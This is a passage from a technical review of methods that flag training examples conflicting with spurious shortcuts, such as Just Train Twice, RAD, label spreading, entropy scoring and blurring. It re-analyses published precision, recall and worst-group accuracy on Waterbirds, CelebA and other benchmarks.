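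Precision depends heavily on ε. With 95% of examples aligned, it is 84% for ε = 1%, 50% for ε = 5% and 32% for ε = 10%. With 99.5% aligned, as in the version of Colored MNIST that Garg and colleagues use, precision is only about 20% for ε = 2%.

The 2% is only an illustration. On Waterbirds, the first-stage network correctly classified 18.6% of the test images in its worst group. The bird and background presumably conflict in that group, so a correct answer means the network departed from the background. With ε set to 18.6%, the formula gives a precision of 19%. That is probably too low, because the network would depart from the background less often when the bird matched it.

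Garg and colleagues' main evidence that their tree isolates minority groups is the "capture rate", the share of a group's test images that ends up in a given branch. This is a measure of recall, so it can be high even when the group makes up only a small share of the branch. In the larger version of their tree for CelebA, one of the hard branches for blond hair receives 60.3% of the blond men and 14.1% of the blond women. The training set has 1,387 blond men and 22,880 blond women, so at those rates the branch would hold about 840 men and 3,200 women. They acknowledge that, under severe class imbalance, a small rate of misrouting can let a large easy group outnumber the real minority in a hard branch.

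### The error sets of Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues used group labels for their training data to check the examples that Just Train Twice had flagged. They report precision and recall for the worst group, the one on which plain training had the lowest test accuracy. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of training set | Recall | Precision | Share of training set flagged |
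|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | about 5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | about 9% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | about 11% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | about 30% |

These precisions somewhat understate the method's performance, because the worst group is tiny and is only one of the groups that can conflict with the shortcut. On MultiNLI, the error set held about 30% of the training data, so a group containing 1% of the training data could not have made up more than about 3% of the error set.

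The whole error set can be reconstructed for Waterbirds. Liu and colleagues report an enrichment factor for each group, which is the group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training set. Multiplying this factor by the group's share of the training set gives its share of the error set. The error set contains 87.5% of the 56 waterbirds on land, or 49 images. If those make up 19.1% of the set, it had about 257 images.

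| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Share of error set | Images flagged | Share of group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land (conflicting) | 56 | 15.92 | 19.1% | 49 | 88% |
| Landbird on water (conflicting) | 184 | 6.97 | 26.5% | 68 | 37% |
| Waterbird on water (aligned) | 1,057 | 2.40 | 52.8% | 136 | 13% |
| Landbird on land (aligned) | 3,498 | 0.02 | 1.5% | 4 | 0.1% |

The two conflicting groups make up a little over 45% of the error set, more than twice the worst-group figure. But the largest group, at about 53%, is waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. The set contains 88% of the waterbirds on land, but recall falls to 49% (about 117 of 240 images) when both conflicting groups are counted.

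Liu and colleagues suggest that class imbalance explains why waterbirds on water were flagged, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. If an image contained no evidence either way, a network would minimise its average loss by giving "waterbird" a probability of 0.23. Its loss would then be 1.47 if the bird was a waterbird and 0.26 if it was a landbird. This fits the table, in which 72% of the flagged images show waterbirds.

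The background clearly matters too, because within each class the first model misclassified a far larger share of the birds on the wrong background (88% against 13% for waterbirds, and 37% against 0.1% for landbirds). Someone who knows the backgrounds can conclude from this comparison that the model relies on them. With only the 257 images, they would first notice that most are waterbirds, and then that more than half of those waterbirds are on water.

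### Rare classes in the other datasets

The same effect is stronger on CelebA. Blond women are 14.1% of the training set but, with an enrichment of 5.42, make up about 76% of the error set. The first model misclassified nearly half of them, even though they are an aligned group. Liu and colleagues again cite the rarity of the label as an explanation, since only 15% of the faces are labelled "blond".

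By the paper's own definition, the conflicting groups on CelebA are blond men and non-blond women, who together make up 45% of the training set. The published enrichment factors imply that they make up only about 10% of the error set, so the method found conflicting examples at a lower rate than random selection would have. The table may contain a mistake, because non-blond women have a lower factor than non-blond men (0.01 against 0.32) even though plain training was less accurate on the women. If the two factors were swapped by mistake, conflicting examples make up about 24% of the error set, which is still below their share of the training set.

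The CivilComments error set consists almost entirely of toxic comments. For all eight identities, toxic comments that mention the identity have an enrichment between 8.48 and 8.58, while non-toxic ones are below 0.1. A model that labelled almost everything non-toxic would produce this pattern whether or not it used identity mentions. The usual worry about this dataset is that models learn to predict toxicity from the mention of an identity, such as Muslims. Non-toxic mentions contradict that shortcut, and the error set leaves out nearly all of them.

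MultiNLI has the lowest precision, but the pattern across its groups is what a negation shortcut would produce. Relative to their number, contradictions with a negation word appear least often in the error set (enrichment 0.19), and neutral pairs with a negation word appear most often (2.2). The error set contains about 6% of the first group and 67% of the second. So a model can still rely on the shortcut when only one example in 45 in its error set belongs to the worst group. The evidence for this comes from comparing groups, which requires group labels.

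Higher precision doesn't necessarily produce a better final model. Liu and colleagues used the group labels to give extra weight to all and only the conflicting examples, which is equivalent to a flag with perfect precision and recall. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% when the imprecise error sets got the extra weight. The error sets probably did better because they also gave extra weight to the rare classes. Removing only the waterbirds on water from the Waterbirds error set lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points.

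### Wrong labels

For a two-class network that uses only the shortcut, wrong labels lower precision just as departures from the shortcut do. If annotators flip a share η of the labels at random, the network's predictions disagree with the recorded labels on conflicting examples with correct labels and on aligned examples with wrong ones. The formula of Garg and colleagues, with η in place of ε, then gives the precision, which is the share of these errors that are conflicting examples. With 95% of examples aligned, 5% label noise reduces precision to 50%, and 20% noise reduces it to 17%. Stromberg and colleagues cite a study in which up to 40% of human-provided image labels were wrong.

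A first model that is robust to label noise puts more mislabelled images in the error set. It predicts an image's true class, so when the recorded label is wrong, the prediction counts as an error. A network that has memorized the wrong label predicts that label instead, so the image has a low loss and isn't flagged.

Stromberg and colleagues measured the effect on two methods that retrain only the last layer of a network. RAD gives extra weight to the errors of a strongly regularized first model. The other is a version of SELF that selects by loss instead of by disagreement, keeping only the errors with the highest loss. They flipped a share of the labels in the data used for retraining and repeated this with ten random seeds. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

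| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| SELF, highest-loss errors | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD with label spreading | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| SELF with label spreading | 92.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Balancing with true group labels | 92.3% | 89.5% | 86.9% | 78.1% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 0.7% means the retrained layer had learned to give the wrong answer, presumably because most of its training examples had flipped labels. Conflicting examples were not scarce, since the retraining data came from the Waterbirds validation set, in which half the birds of each class stand on the wrong background. The gap between RAD and SELF at 10% noise suggests that narrowing the selection to the highest losses mostly raises the share of wrong labels.

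Results varied on other datasets. On CelebA, RAD still scored 81.8% at 10% noise but fell to 0% at 20%. On Colored MNIST, it lost less than 5 points even at 30% noise.

### Correcting the labels first

Label spreading, the remedy in the table, replaces each example's label with the majority label among its nearest neighbours in the network's internal features. If 20% of labels are wrong and an example's 15 nearest neighbours all belong to its class, the majority label is wrong only about 0.4% of the time. At 30% noise this rises to 5%, which is consistent with Stromberg and colleagues' finding that noisier data needed more neighbours. One round of spreading removed most of the noise.

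This works when each class forms a tight cluster in the network's features. Stromberg and colleagues used features from a network trained on clean labels, and added noise only to the data for the last layer. They cite other work suggesting that features are fairly robust to label noise, but a later test shows that the assumption matters. Jo and colleagues put the noise in the training set itself and obtained much lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from the same method:

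| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD with label spreading, clean features | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| RAD with label spreading, noisy training set | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| AFR, which reweights by loss | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Group DRO, with true group labels | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Optimal transport reweighting | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

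The first row repeats the results of Stromberg and colleagues, and the others come from Jo and colleagues. Group DRO lost 38 points even though it was given the true groups, so identifying the shortcut does not protect a method that then focuses on high losses within each group.

The last row is the method that Jo and colleagues propose, which doesn't use the loss to choose examples:

1. Build a reference set from validation images with correct labels and known groups, mostly or entirely from the conflicting groups.
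2. Within each recorded class, compute the cheapest way to match the training images to the reference images, where the cost of a match is the squared distance between their features. This is an optimal transport problem.
3. For each training image, work out how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for more. Call this value v.
4. Train once, with each image weighted in proportion to e^(−v/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are.

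A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" gets a low weight because it looks little like the reference waterbirds on land. In the test without added noise, the average weight was 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 6.32 for landbirds on water, compared with 1.87 for waterbirds on water and 0.31 for landbirds on land. The method is a good way to correct for a known shortcut in noisy data, because it handles both label noise and examples that conflict with the shortcut. It doesn't help find an unknown shortcut, because somebody must first know the shortcut and label examples of it.

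### Noise concentrated in the conflicting groups

Jo and colleagues also put all the wrong labels in the minority groups. When 10% of the labels in those groups were wrong, RAD with label spreading had a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 79.4% on CelebA. When 60% were wrong, its accuracy fell to 7.5% and 63.7%, while their own method reached 78.3% and 84.8%.

The two conflicting groups on Waterbirds have only 240 images, so a 60% noise rate in them amounts to 144 wrong labels, or 3% of the training set. A dataset with so few errors could easily pass an overall check of label quality. Once more than half the labels in a group are wrong, a vote among its members will also tend to confirm the wrong ones.

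This kind of noise affects the loss differently from random noise. A waterbird on land mislabelled "landbird" has a label that matches its background, so a network that used only the background would predict that label and have a low loss on the image. With 144 of the 240 labels flipped, that network's errors would be exactly the 96 conflicting images whose labels were still correct. The error set would identify conflicting images with perfect precision but only 40% recall, and an analyst could not tell from the size of the losses or the images in the error set that the other 144 were missing.

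### Scoring examples without their labels

Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, choose which examples to emphasise without using the recorded labels. They found that the scores used by Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice mix correctly labelled conflicting examples with mislabelled aligned ones. Removing the mislabelled examples first didn't help, because the standard methods they tried also removed most of the conflicting examples, along with almost all of the nearly 5,000 wrong labels in the data. The same methods kept the conflicting examples when Ahn and Yun used their knowledge of the groups to give those examples 50 times the weight.

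They therefore emphasise conflicting examples first and deal with noise afterwards:

1. Train a network briefly, split the examples into a low-loss and a high-loss cluster, and continue training on the low-loss cluster only. These should be mostly aligned examples with correct labels.
2. Compute the entropy of this biased network's prediction for every example.
3. Train the final model with a noise-tolerant loss, drawing examples with a probability proportional to their entropy.

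The biased network should be confident about an image that aligns with the shortcut, whatever its recorded label, so a wrong label doesn't raise the score. It should be less confident about an image that conflicts with the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on test data where the shortcut is uninformative. The BAR and face datasets have 10% label noise. The face task is to recognise gender, with age as the shortcut.

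| Dataset | Plain training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 1% conflicting, 10% noise | 39.2% | 29.9% | 63.2% | 91.8% |
| Colored MNIST, 5% conflicting, 50% noise | 70.1% | 58.0% | 77.2% | 94.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% conflicting, 10% noise | 25.4% | 24.5% | 23.8% | 26.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% conflicting, 50% noise | 31.9% | 29.7% | 24.5% | 35.3% |
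| BAR (actions) | 54.4% | 53.6% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Faces | 71.4% | 54.4% | 70.2% | 75.2% |

Learning from Failure did worse than plain training in every row. Just Train Twice gained 24 points in the first row, even though mislabelled aligned images outnumbered correctly labelled conflicting ones by roughly ten to one. Ahn and Yun tuned it on noisy, biased validation data. That is harsher than the usual procedure, but closer to the data a user with an unknown shortcut would have.

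Entropy also has weaknesses. A network that relied on the shortcut with complete confidence would have low entropy on conflicting images too, so the method needs a network that is biased but less certain when the two features disagree. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting images, the gain over plain training was only 0.6 points. Entropy is also high for blurred and ambiguous images, so this score removes one rival explanation but not intrinsic difficulty. Entropy-based methods may also perform worse on clean data. Stromberg and colleagues quote results for END, another such method, which stayed between 81.8% and 84.2% on Waterbirds at all noise levels. It beat RAD at 10% noise and above, but RAD was more than 8 points better without noise.

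### Whether mislabelled examples have erratic losses

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that mislabelled examples have erratic losses over the course of training, whereas examples from underrepresented groups have consistently high losses. If so, a method that repeatedly selects the highest-loss examples would mostly select the underrepresented ones, and the noise would average out.

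Wang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for a result about recognising images unlike the training data. They train an ensemble whose members concentrate, to different degrees, on the highest-loss part of each batch, and use the members' disagreement to recognise such images. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels flipped, their ensemble told CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images with an AUC of 83.6%, against 78.9% for a version that emphasised random examples. Choosing by loss was therefore better than choosing at random even with noisy labels, although the noise did hurt their method, whose AUC on clean labels was 91.4%. But they didn't report the losses of mislabelled and underrepresented examples separately, and CIFAR-10 has no marked minority groups to compare.

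The other results mostly count against the explanation. A wrong label stays the same in every epoch, so there is no obvious reason for its loss to be erratic before the network memorizes it. Ahn and Yun also tested methods for removing mislabelled examples and found that they removed most of the conflicting ones too, which would be surprising if the two kinds had clearly different loss histories.

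Underrepresented examples are not always selected consistently either. The closest comparison is CVaR DRO, which also keeps reselecting the examples with the highest loss. Liu and colleagues found that the share of waterbirds on land in its selection oscillated between 1% and 10% during training, and that it sometimes selected as few as 20% of them. This is partly because emphasising these examples lowers their loss, which would also happen in Wang and colleagues' ensemble. The claim could still hold for some networks and some kinds of noise. Recording every example's loss in each epoch, on data with known groups and known wrong labels, would be a fairly easy way to settle it.

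The damage Stromberg and colleagues report rules out a weaker version of the claim, that a single snapshot of the losses is enough to tell the two apart. It doesn't directly refute the claim itself, because RAD and SELF select their examples once.

### Data without a shortcut

If no examples conflict with a shortcut, any flag has zero precision, but it can still select examples. A rule that flags the highest-loss tenth of each class will do so on any dataset, and an error set is empty only if the first model makes no errors. Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that their method for scoring conflicting examples flags hard examples when the data has no shortcut.

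Rarity alone can look like a shortcut. In one dataset that Garg and colleagues use, the task is to classify handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, and the training set keeps only 5% of the 8s. Nobody gave the 8s a misleading colour or background, but the hard branch for the digits 5 to 9 still received 71.4% of the 8s in the test set, while the easy branch kept 86.4% of the other digits in that class. Garg and colleagues correctly treat this as the discovery of a hidden group, but a user who took the hard branch as evidence of a shortcut would wrongly look for a misleading feature.

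Balancing the classes doesn't remove the problem, because some are harder than others. In Pukowski and Osmani's experiment on CIFAR-10, which has equally many images of each class, cats were 10% of the images but about 22% of the errors. CIFAR-10 may contain some natural shortcuts, such as blue sky behind aeroplanes, but they aren't needed to explain the lower accuracy on cats, since small pictures of cats and dogs are easy to confuse. Cats were thus about 2.2 times as common among the errors as in the dataset. Liu and colleagues found the same enrichment for the worst group of MultiNLI, where the negation shortcut is well documented.

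## How underfitting and memorization change the signal

Which examples have high loss also depends on the stage of training. At the start, every example has a high loss because the network has learned nothing. If the network then learns the shortcut, loss falls further on aligned examples than on conflicting ones. A large network eventually fits every training example, and this difference disappears.

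A simplified model by Qiu and colleagues makes it possible to put numbers on this. They treat the network's output as the sum of a core part with strength c and a shortcut part with strength s. Both parts support the correct label of an aligned example, while the shortcut part counts against the correct label of a conflicting one. The probability of the correct label is therefore

1 / (1 + e^−(c + s)) for aligned examples and 1 / (1 + e^−(c − s)) for conflicting ones.

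A network that has learned only the shortcut has the lowest average loss when the probability it assigns to the correct label on aligned examples equals those examples' share of the data. For Waterbirds that share is 0.95, which makes s about 2.94.

The table tracks the loss on three images: a waterbird on water, a waterbird on land, and a waterbird on water where both the bird and the background are too unclear to affect the prediction. The strengths in the third row are invented.

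| Stage | Aligned | Conflicting | Hard aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned (c = 0, s = 0) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Background learned (c = 0, s = 2.94) | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.69 |
| Bird and background equally strong (c = s = 2.94) | 0.003 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All images memorized | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

A loss of 0.69 occurs in every column and in three of the four rows, so it does not identify the kind of image or the stage of training.

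The average training loss is also a poor guide to whether a network relies on a shortcut. On Waterbirds, a network that used only the background would have an average loss of 0.20, but so would one that ignored the background and gave every correct label a probability of 0.82. Only an average close to zero is unambiguous, because the network has then fitted nearly every example and the gap in loss between examples that match the shortcut and those that don't has closed.

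The hard image in the table has to be unclear in two ways, because a faint waterbird on an obvious lake would have a loss of only 0.05 in the second row. A network that uses the background doesn't need to see the bird. Fazla and Hashemi similarly conclude from their theorem that, early in training, the shortcut raises or lowers the loss regardless of how strong the core feature is. When the gap is widest, the hard aligned examples that get flagged are therefore mainly those with an unclear or unusual shortcut feature.

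### Why the gap opens and closes

Learning the shortcut slows learning of the core feature. Qiu and colleagues find that, in their simplified model, learning the shortcut multiplies the gradient towards the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is the share of aligned examples. The multiplier is 0.75 when 75% of examples are aligned, 0.19 at 95% and 0.04 at 99%. Strong correlations should therefore produce a long-lasting gap, so the timing of a loss measurement matters less.

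The gap can close because the network learns the core feature or because it memorizes the conflicting examples. Qiu and colleagues found that a network given unlimited fresh examples eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when 99% of examples were aligned. Waterbirds has only 240 conflicting images. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on it to 100% training accuracy, but the network still misclassified 40% of the worst test group. A low loss on conflicting training examples is therefore poor evidence that a network has stopped relying on the shortcut.

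You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for memorization inside a network trained on Waterbirds. Its accuracy on training and test images was as follows:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (aligned) | 97.34% | 96.98% |
| Landbird on water (conflicting) | 47.83% | 35.68% |
| Waterbird on land (conflicting) | 69.64% | 56.98% |
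| Waterbird on water (aligned) | 97.63% | 96.26% |

The gap between training and test accuracy is about 12 points for both conflicting groups and less than 1.5 points for the aligned ones, which suggests that the network had memorized some conflicting images. You et al. then switched off up to three of the channels (groups of units that share a filter) with the largest gradients for each group. This changed training accuracy by as much as 11.96 points in a conflicting group, or 22 of the 184 landbirds on water, but by at most 2.15 points in an aligned group. Test accuracy on the conflicting groups stayed relatively stable, as would be expected if those channels stored individual training images.

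This network was still far from memorizing its training set. Based on the group sizes, it misclassified about 231 training images, 113 of which were conflicting, so its error set had 49% precision and 47% recall for conflicting images. Sagawa and colleagues' network, also produced by ordinary training on the same images, had an empty error set.

Large image networks trained in the usual way often leave an empty or nearly empty error set. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that large convolutional and residual networks performed best on test data after fitting every training label, even when many labels were wrong, and that stopping earlier brought no visible benefit. Someone training for average accuracy therefore has little reason to stop while the losses still separate aligned from conflicting examples.

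### The stopping time of Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice depends on stopping the first model's training while the gap exists. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied the length of the first stage between 20 and 100 epochs. The final model's worst-group accuracy was high when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 epochs. It was lower when the stage was shorter or longer, because the error sets were less informative.

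The error set can fail in two ways, probably with different causes. If training stops too early, the model still misclassifies many aligned images it would soon have learned, so the error set contains too many false alarms. If training runs too long, the model begins to memorize the conflicting images, and they drop out of the error set. The size of the error set doesn't show which has happened, because a small set could mean that the model learned to recognize the bird or that it memorized the conflicting images.

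The result also shows a limit of Fazla and Hashemi's theorem, which concerns the average over random starting parameters. On that average, the losses separate the two kinds of example from the start of training until some unspecified time. In a single network, the early gap may be smaller than the random differences between examples, so stopping early may not be safe.

The 40-to-60-epoch range also doesn't carry over to other settings. Kumar notes that another method, SPARE, separates examples by the model's outputs in the first one or two epochs. How much a network learns in an epoch depends on the learning rate, the size of the dataset and whether the network is pretrained. Liu and colleagues found their range using group-labelled validation data, which someone looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't have.

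### Why updating the selection can fail

CVaR DRO avoids having to choose when to select examples, because at every step it reselects the fraction α with the highest loss and trains only on those. If the conflicting examples have the highest losses, this should be close to training on them directly.

Selecting the highest-loss examples changes the losses. Training on conflicting examples lowers their loss until other examples replace them in the selection. The conflicting examples then get no weight, so their loss can rise until they are selected again. Which examples have the highest loss at a given step therefore depends partly on which ones the model has recently trained on.

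This would explain the alternating selection that Liu and colleagues saw on Waterbirds. The best setting, α = 0.2, selected about 959 images. There were only a quarter as many conflicting images, so at least three quarters of the selected images had to be aligned.

On CelebA, the best α was 0.00852, which selects 1,387 faces, exactly the number of blond men in the training set. The selection contained only 13% of those men. The error set of Just Train Twice contained nearly 95% of them, but it was about ten times as large as the selection. On MultiNLI, where α was 0.5, the weight on the worst group fell steadily during training.

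Liu and colleagues tested whether the repeated selection was the cause by adding it to Just Train Twice. They trained the first model for 50 epochs as usual, then replaced the error set at regular intervals with the second model's current errors. They retuned the other settings for each interval.

| Error set recomputed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 epochs | 89.2% | 77.1% |
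| Every 20 epochs | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| Every 30 epochs | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| Every 50 epochs | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| Never | 93.3% | 86.7% |

Frequent updates lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 15 points, while updating every 50 epochs did not. We would expect this if the second model had begun to correct for the shortcut. That wouldn't explain why updating every 10 epochs worked better than every 20, but the difference may just be variation between runs.

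In another test, Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the original error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. For reweighting, the share of each group in the set therefore matters much more than which individual images it contains.

### When both features emerge together

In the cases described so far, the model learned the shortcut first and the core feature later. When Qiu and colleagues varied the complexity of both features, these two phases were not always separable.

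The difference between the two kinds of artificial feature explains why. A parity feature is the product of several entries, each +1 or −1. It is useless to the network until the network has found all of the entries, because any missing one can still flip the sign. If the shortcut has far fewer entries than the core feature, there is a long period when the network has learned the shortcut perfectly and the core feature not at all, so the examples it gets wrong are those where the two conflict.

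A staircase feature depends on the sign of a sum such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …

The first term alone predicts the feature fairly well, and each further term improves the prediction. With a 7-step shortcut and a 14-step core feature, the network learns the first steps of both at the same time. Its early errors come both from steps of either feature that it hasn't learned yet and from conflicts between the features, and there may be no point in training when conflicts cause most of the errors.

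This is why Just Train Twice found the conflicting examples in the parity data but not in the staircase data. SPARE showed the same pattern, and better tuning of the stopping time can't fix the failure on the staircase data. Qiu and colleagues argue that staircase features resemble real data more closely, because what a network learns first helps it learn the rest. That seems plausible for tasks like recognising a bird, where colour, outline and beak each help a little, although Waterbirds behaves more like the parity case.

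When the correlation was strong, their networks also kept the shortcut in their internal features after learning the core feature, and the weights on it stayed stable. When only about 60% of examples were aligned, the shortcut faded as the network learned the core feature. The gap in the losses can therefore close while the network still contains a shortcut that could affect predictions when the core feature is faint.

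### The optimizer changes which examples have a high loss

If high loss depended mostly on the examples, different training procedures should produce similar lists of high-loss examples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* by changing one setting of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Adam-family optimizers divide each parameter's update by a running average of its squared gradients, raised to a power p. Ordinary Adam uses p = 0.5, and p = 0 turns the scaling off.

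They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with eight values of p from −0.4 to 0.3. They then compared the tenth of the training images with the highest final loss, using the number of images in both lists divided by the number in either. Because the lists are equally long, this overlap also gives the share of each list that appears in the other:

| Lists compared | Overlap | Share of each list in common |
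|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring values of p | 0.16 to 0.29 | 28% to 45% |
| Lowest and highest p | about 0.125 | about 22% |
| Two random tenths, for comparison | 0.053 | 10% |

At the lower learning rate, which gave these overlaps, the networks with the lowest and highest p had similar test accuracy (77.58% and 77.09%), but almost four fifths of the high-loss images for one were not high-loss for the other. Someone who inspected a single list to find problems in the dataset would therefore reach conclusions that depended heavily on the optimizer.

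The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some networks had fit their training data more closely than others. The average training loss was 0.092 at the lowest p and 0.0007 at the highest. When nearly all losses are close to zero, small random differences in training can determine which images rank in the top tenth. Comparing runs that differed only in their random seed would show how much of the change is due to the optimizer.

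Zhang and colleagues show in a separate experiment on artificial data that training progress affects high test losses. After a fixed number of epochs, raising p from 0 to 0.5 cut the training loss from 0.483 to 0.001 and raised the 95th percentile of the test loss from 0.910 to 3.320. When they compared the networks at the same training loss of about 0.5, the 95th percentile stayed near 0.90 for all of them. Comparisons of high-loss examples between models should therefore match the models by training loss, not by number of epochs.

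The CIFAR-100 result doesn't necessarily undermine reweighting. Liu and colleagues found that swapping individual images within a group had almost no effect, so two lists with few images in common might work equally well if conflicting examples made up the same proportion of each. We can't check this on CIFAR-100 because it has no group labels.

### Averaging over epochs and pairing biased models

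Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, avoid having to choose a stopping time by averaging each example's score over all epochs. The score is 1 − p, where p is a biased model's probability for the recorded label. Examples that conflict with the bias still have a raised average after the model memorizes them, because the average includes their scores from earlier epochs.

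They also try to prevent the memorization, using two biased models that differ only in their starting parameters. For each example, the rule depends on which models give the label a probability above a threshold:

- If both do, both models train on the example, which is probably aligned.
- If neither does, both skip it, since it may be conflicting.
- If only one does, that model may have memorized the example, so the method changes its parameters to raise the loss on the example again.

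The table shows how well different scores rank conflicting examples above aligned ones. Average precision summarises precision over all cut-offs. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 2% on this version of Colored MNIST and 1% on this version of CelebA.

| Score | Colored MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, end of training | 27.0% | 13.3% |
| Ordinary model, stopped early | 45.6% | 47.9% |
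| Ordinary model, averaged over epochs | 53.8% | 46.5% |
| Learning from Failure's biased model | 37.0% | 27.8% |
| The same model, averaged over epochs | 89.3% | 52.1% |
| One model trained only on confident examples, averaged | 95.0% | 61.5% |
| Two such models checking each other, averaged | 98.8% | 67.6% |

Averaging did about as well as early stopping and doesn't require picking an epoch. Combining averaging with a model that stays biased produced larger gains.

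It doesn't remove the confusion with hard examples. Over the four stages in the first table, the aligned Waterbirds image has an average score of 0.14, the conflicting one 0.49 and the hard aligned one 0.38. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a high confidence threshold excludes relatively hard aligned examples from the biased models' training, which gives those examples high scores too. The best threshold depends on the task's difficulty and the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues used 0.5 for Colored MNIST, 0.1 for Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.9 for the two-class datasets.

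Their results on harder images fit this. When 0.5% of the training images were conflicting in both tests, the method had 99.6% precision on Colored MNIST but 76.0% on one version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, where recall was slightly higher. Rarity therefore can't explain the difference in precision. It probably comes from aligned images whose objects are hard to recognise in small, corrupted photographs, though the two tests also used different networks.

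On Waterbirds, precision was 77.7% and recall 65.2%, compared with roughly 46% and 49% for the error set of Just Train Twice. However, Zhao and colleagues first balanced the two classes, which removed the main source of false alarms in that error set. On digits whose colours were unrelated to the labels, the method flagged hard examples instead, and accuracy was 96.8%, versus 97.8% with plain training. The method is therefore fairly safe for training a model, but a high score is not evidence that a shortcut exists.

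### Clustering whole loss histories

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues cluster the examples in each class by their full sequence of losses instead of their average loss, and treat the smaller cluster as conflicting. They found that the share of conflicting examples identifiable from a single epoch falls quickly during training, and at different rates on Waterbirds and CelebA, so a stopping time that suits one dataset may not suit another. The average loss histories of aligned and conflicting examples remain clearly different even when the final losses are the same.

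A loss history can in principle also distinguish some hard examples from conflicting ones. In the first table, the conflicting image's loss rises from 0.69 to 3.00 and then falls, while the hard aligned image's loss stays at 0.69 until the network memorizes the image. Across these four losses, the hard image is closer to the ordinary aligned image than to the conflicting one. But an aligned image with a wrong label would have the same history as a conflicting image, because its background is also associated with a label other than the recorded one.

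The smaller clusters contained only 41% of the conflicting images on both Waterbirds and CelebA, 29% on Colored MNIST and 66% on a version in which the network had to tell odd digits from even ones. The method still improved worst-group accuracy without group labels, from 44.86% to 55.92% on Waterbirds and from 34.81% to 40.00% on CelebA. Group DRO reached 68.54% on Waterbirds and 85.74% on CelebA.

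Clustering removes the need to choose an epoch, but it always produces a smaller cluster, whether or not there is a shortcut. As a control, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran the method on the original CUB photographs. These have no known shortcut, so the smaller clusters presumably held mostly hard or unusual birds. Average accuracy fell from 74.81% to 72.98%, and accuracy on the worst of the 200 species rose from 16.67% to 18.89%.

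### Blurring the images after training

Kumar starts from a fully trained network, whose losses no longer separate the groups. The idea is that the network classifies aligned images by a shared rule but fits conflicting ones individually, and that individual fits are more fragile. The test blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted label changes. The blur covers about a tenth of the image's width, enough to destroy fine detail but leave the coarse layout and colours. The test needs two predictions per image but no stopping time, cut-off or group labels.

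On Waterbirds, the test flagged the following shares:

| Group | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (aligned) | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water (conflicting) | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land (conflicting) | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water (aligned) | 1,057 | 3.5% |

Recall was 70.4%, but precision was only 36.6% because 293 of the 462 flagged images were aligned. Even so, retraining with the flagged images gave a worst-group accuracy within 5 points of the 85.8% that Kumar reached with the true groups. These results come from one dataset, one random seed and one blur level.

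The flags may have a simpler explanation than fragile memorization. Blurring removes the details of a bird but leaves a lake or forest recognisable. A network that used both bird and background would lose much of its evidence for the bird and switch to the label that matches the background. This would happen on conflicting images whether the network had memorized them or learned to recognise birds. If so, the test is still useful for finding conflicting examples, but it works because this shortcut survives blurring, and it might fail for a shortcut based on fine detail. Comparing blurring with other changes to the images, such as added noise, would help to decide between the explanations.

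Blurring largely solves the timing problem. Preliminary results suggest that the signal is weaker earlier in training, so the method still depends on when it is applied. But checking that a network has fitted its training data doesn't require knowing the groups.

The blurring method doesn't solve the problem of hard examples. A network may also memorize a half-hidden bird or a mislabelled photograph, and blurring could change those predictions just as easily. About 87% of the method's false alarms were landbirds on land, whereas nearly all of Just Train Twice's false alarms were waterbirds on water. Flagging only the images that both methods select might therefore raise precision considerably but lower recall somewhat.

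### Separate scores for the shortcut and the core feature

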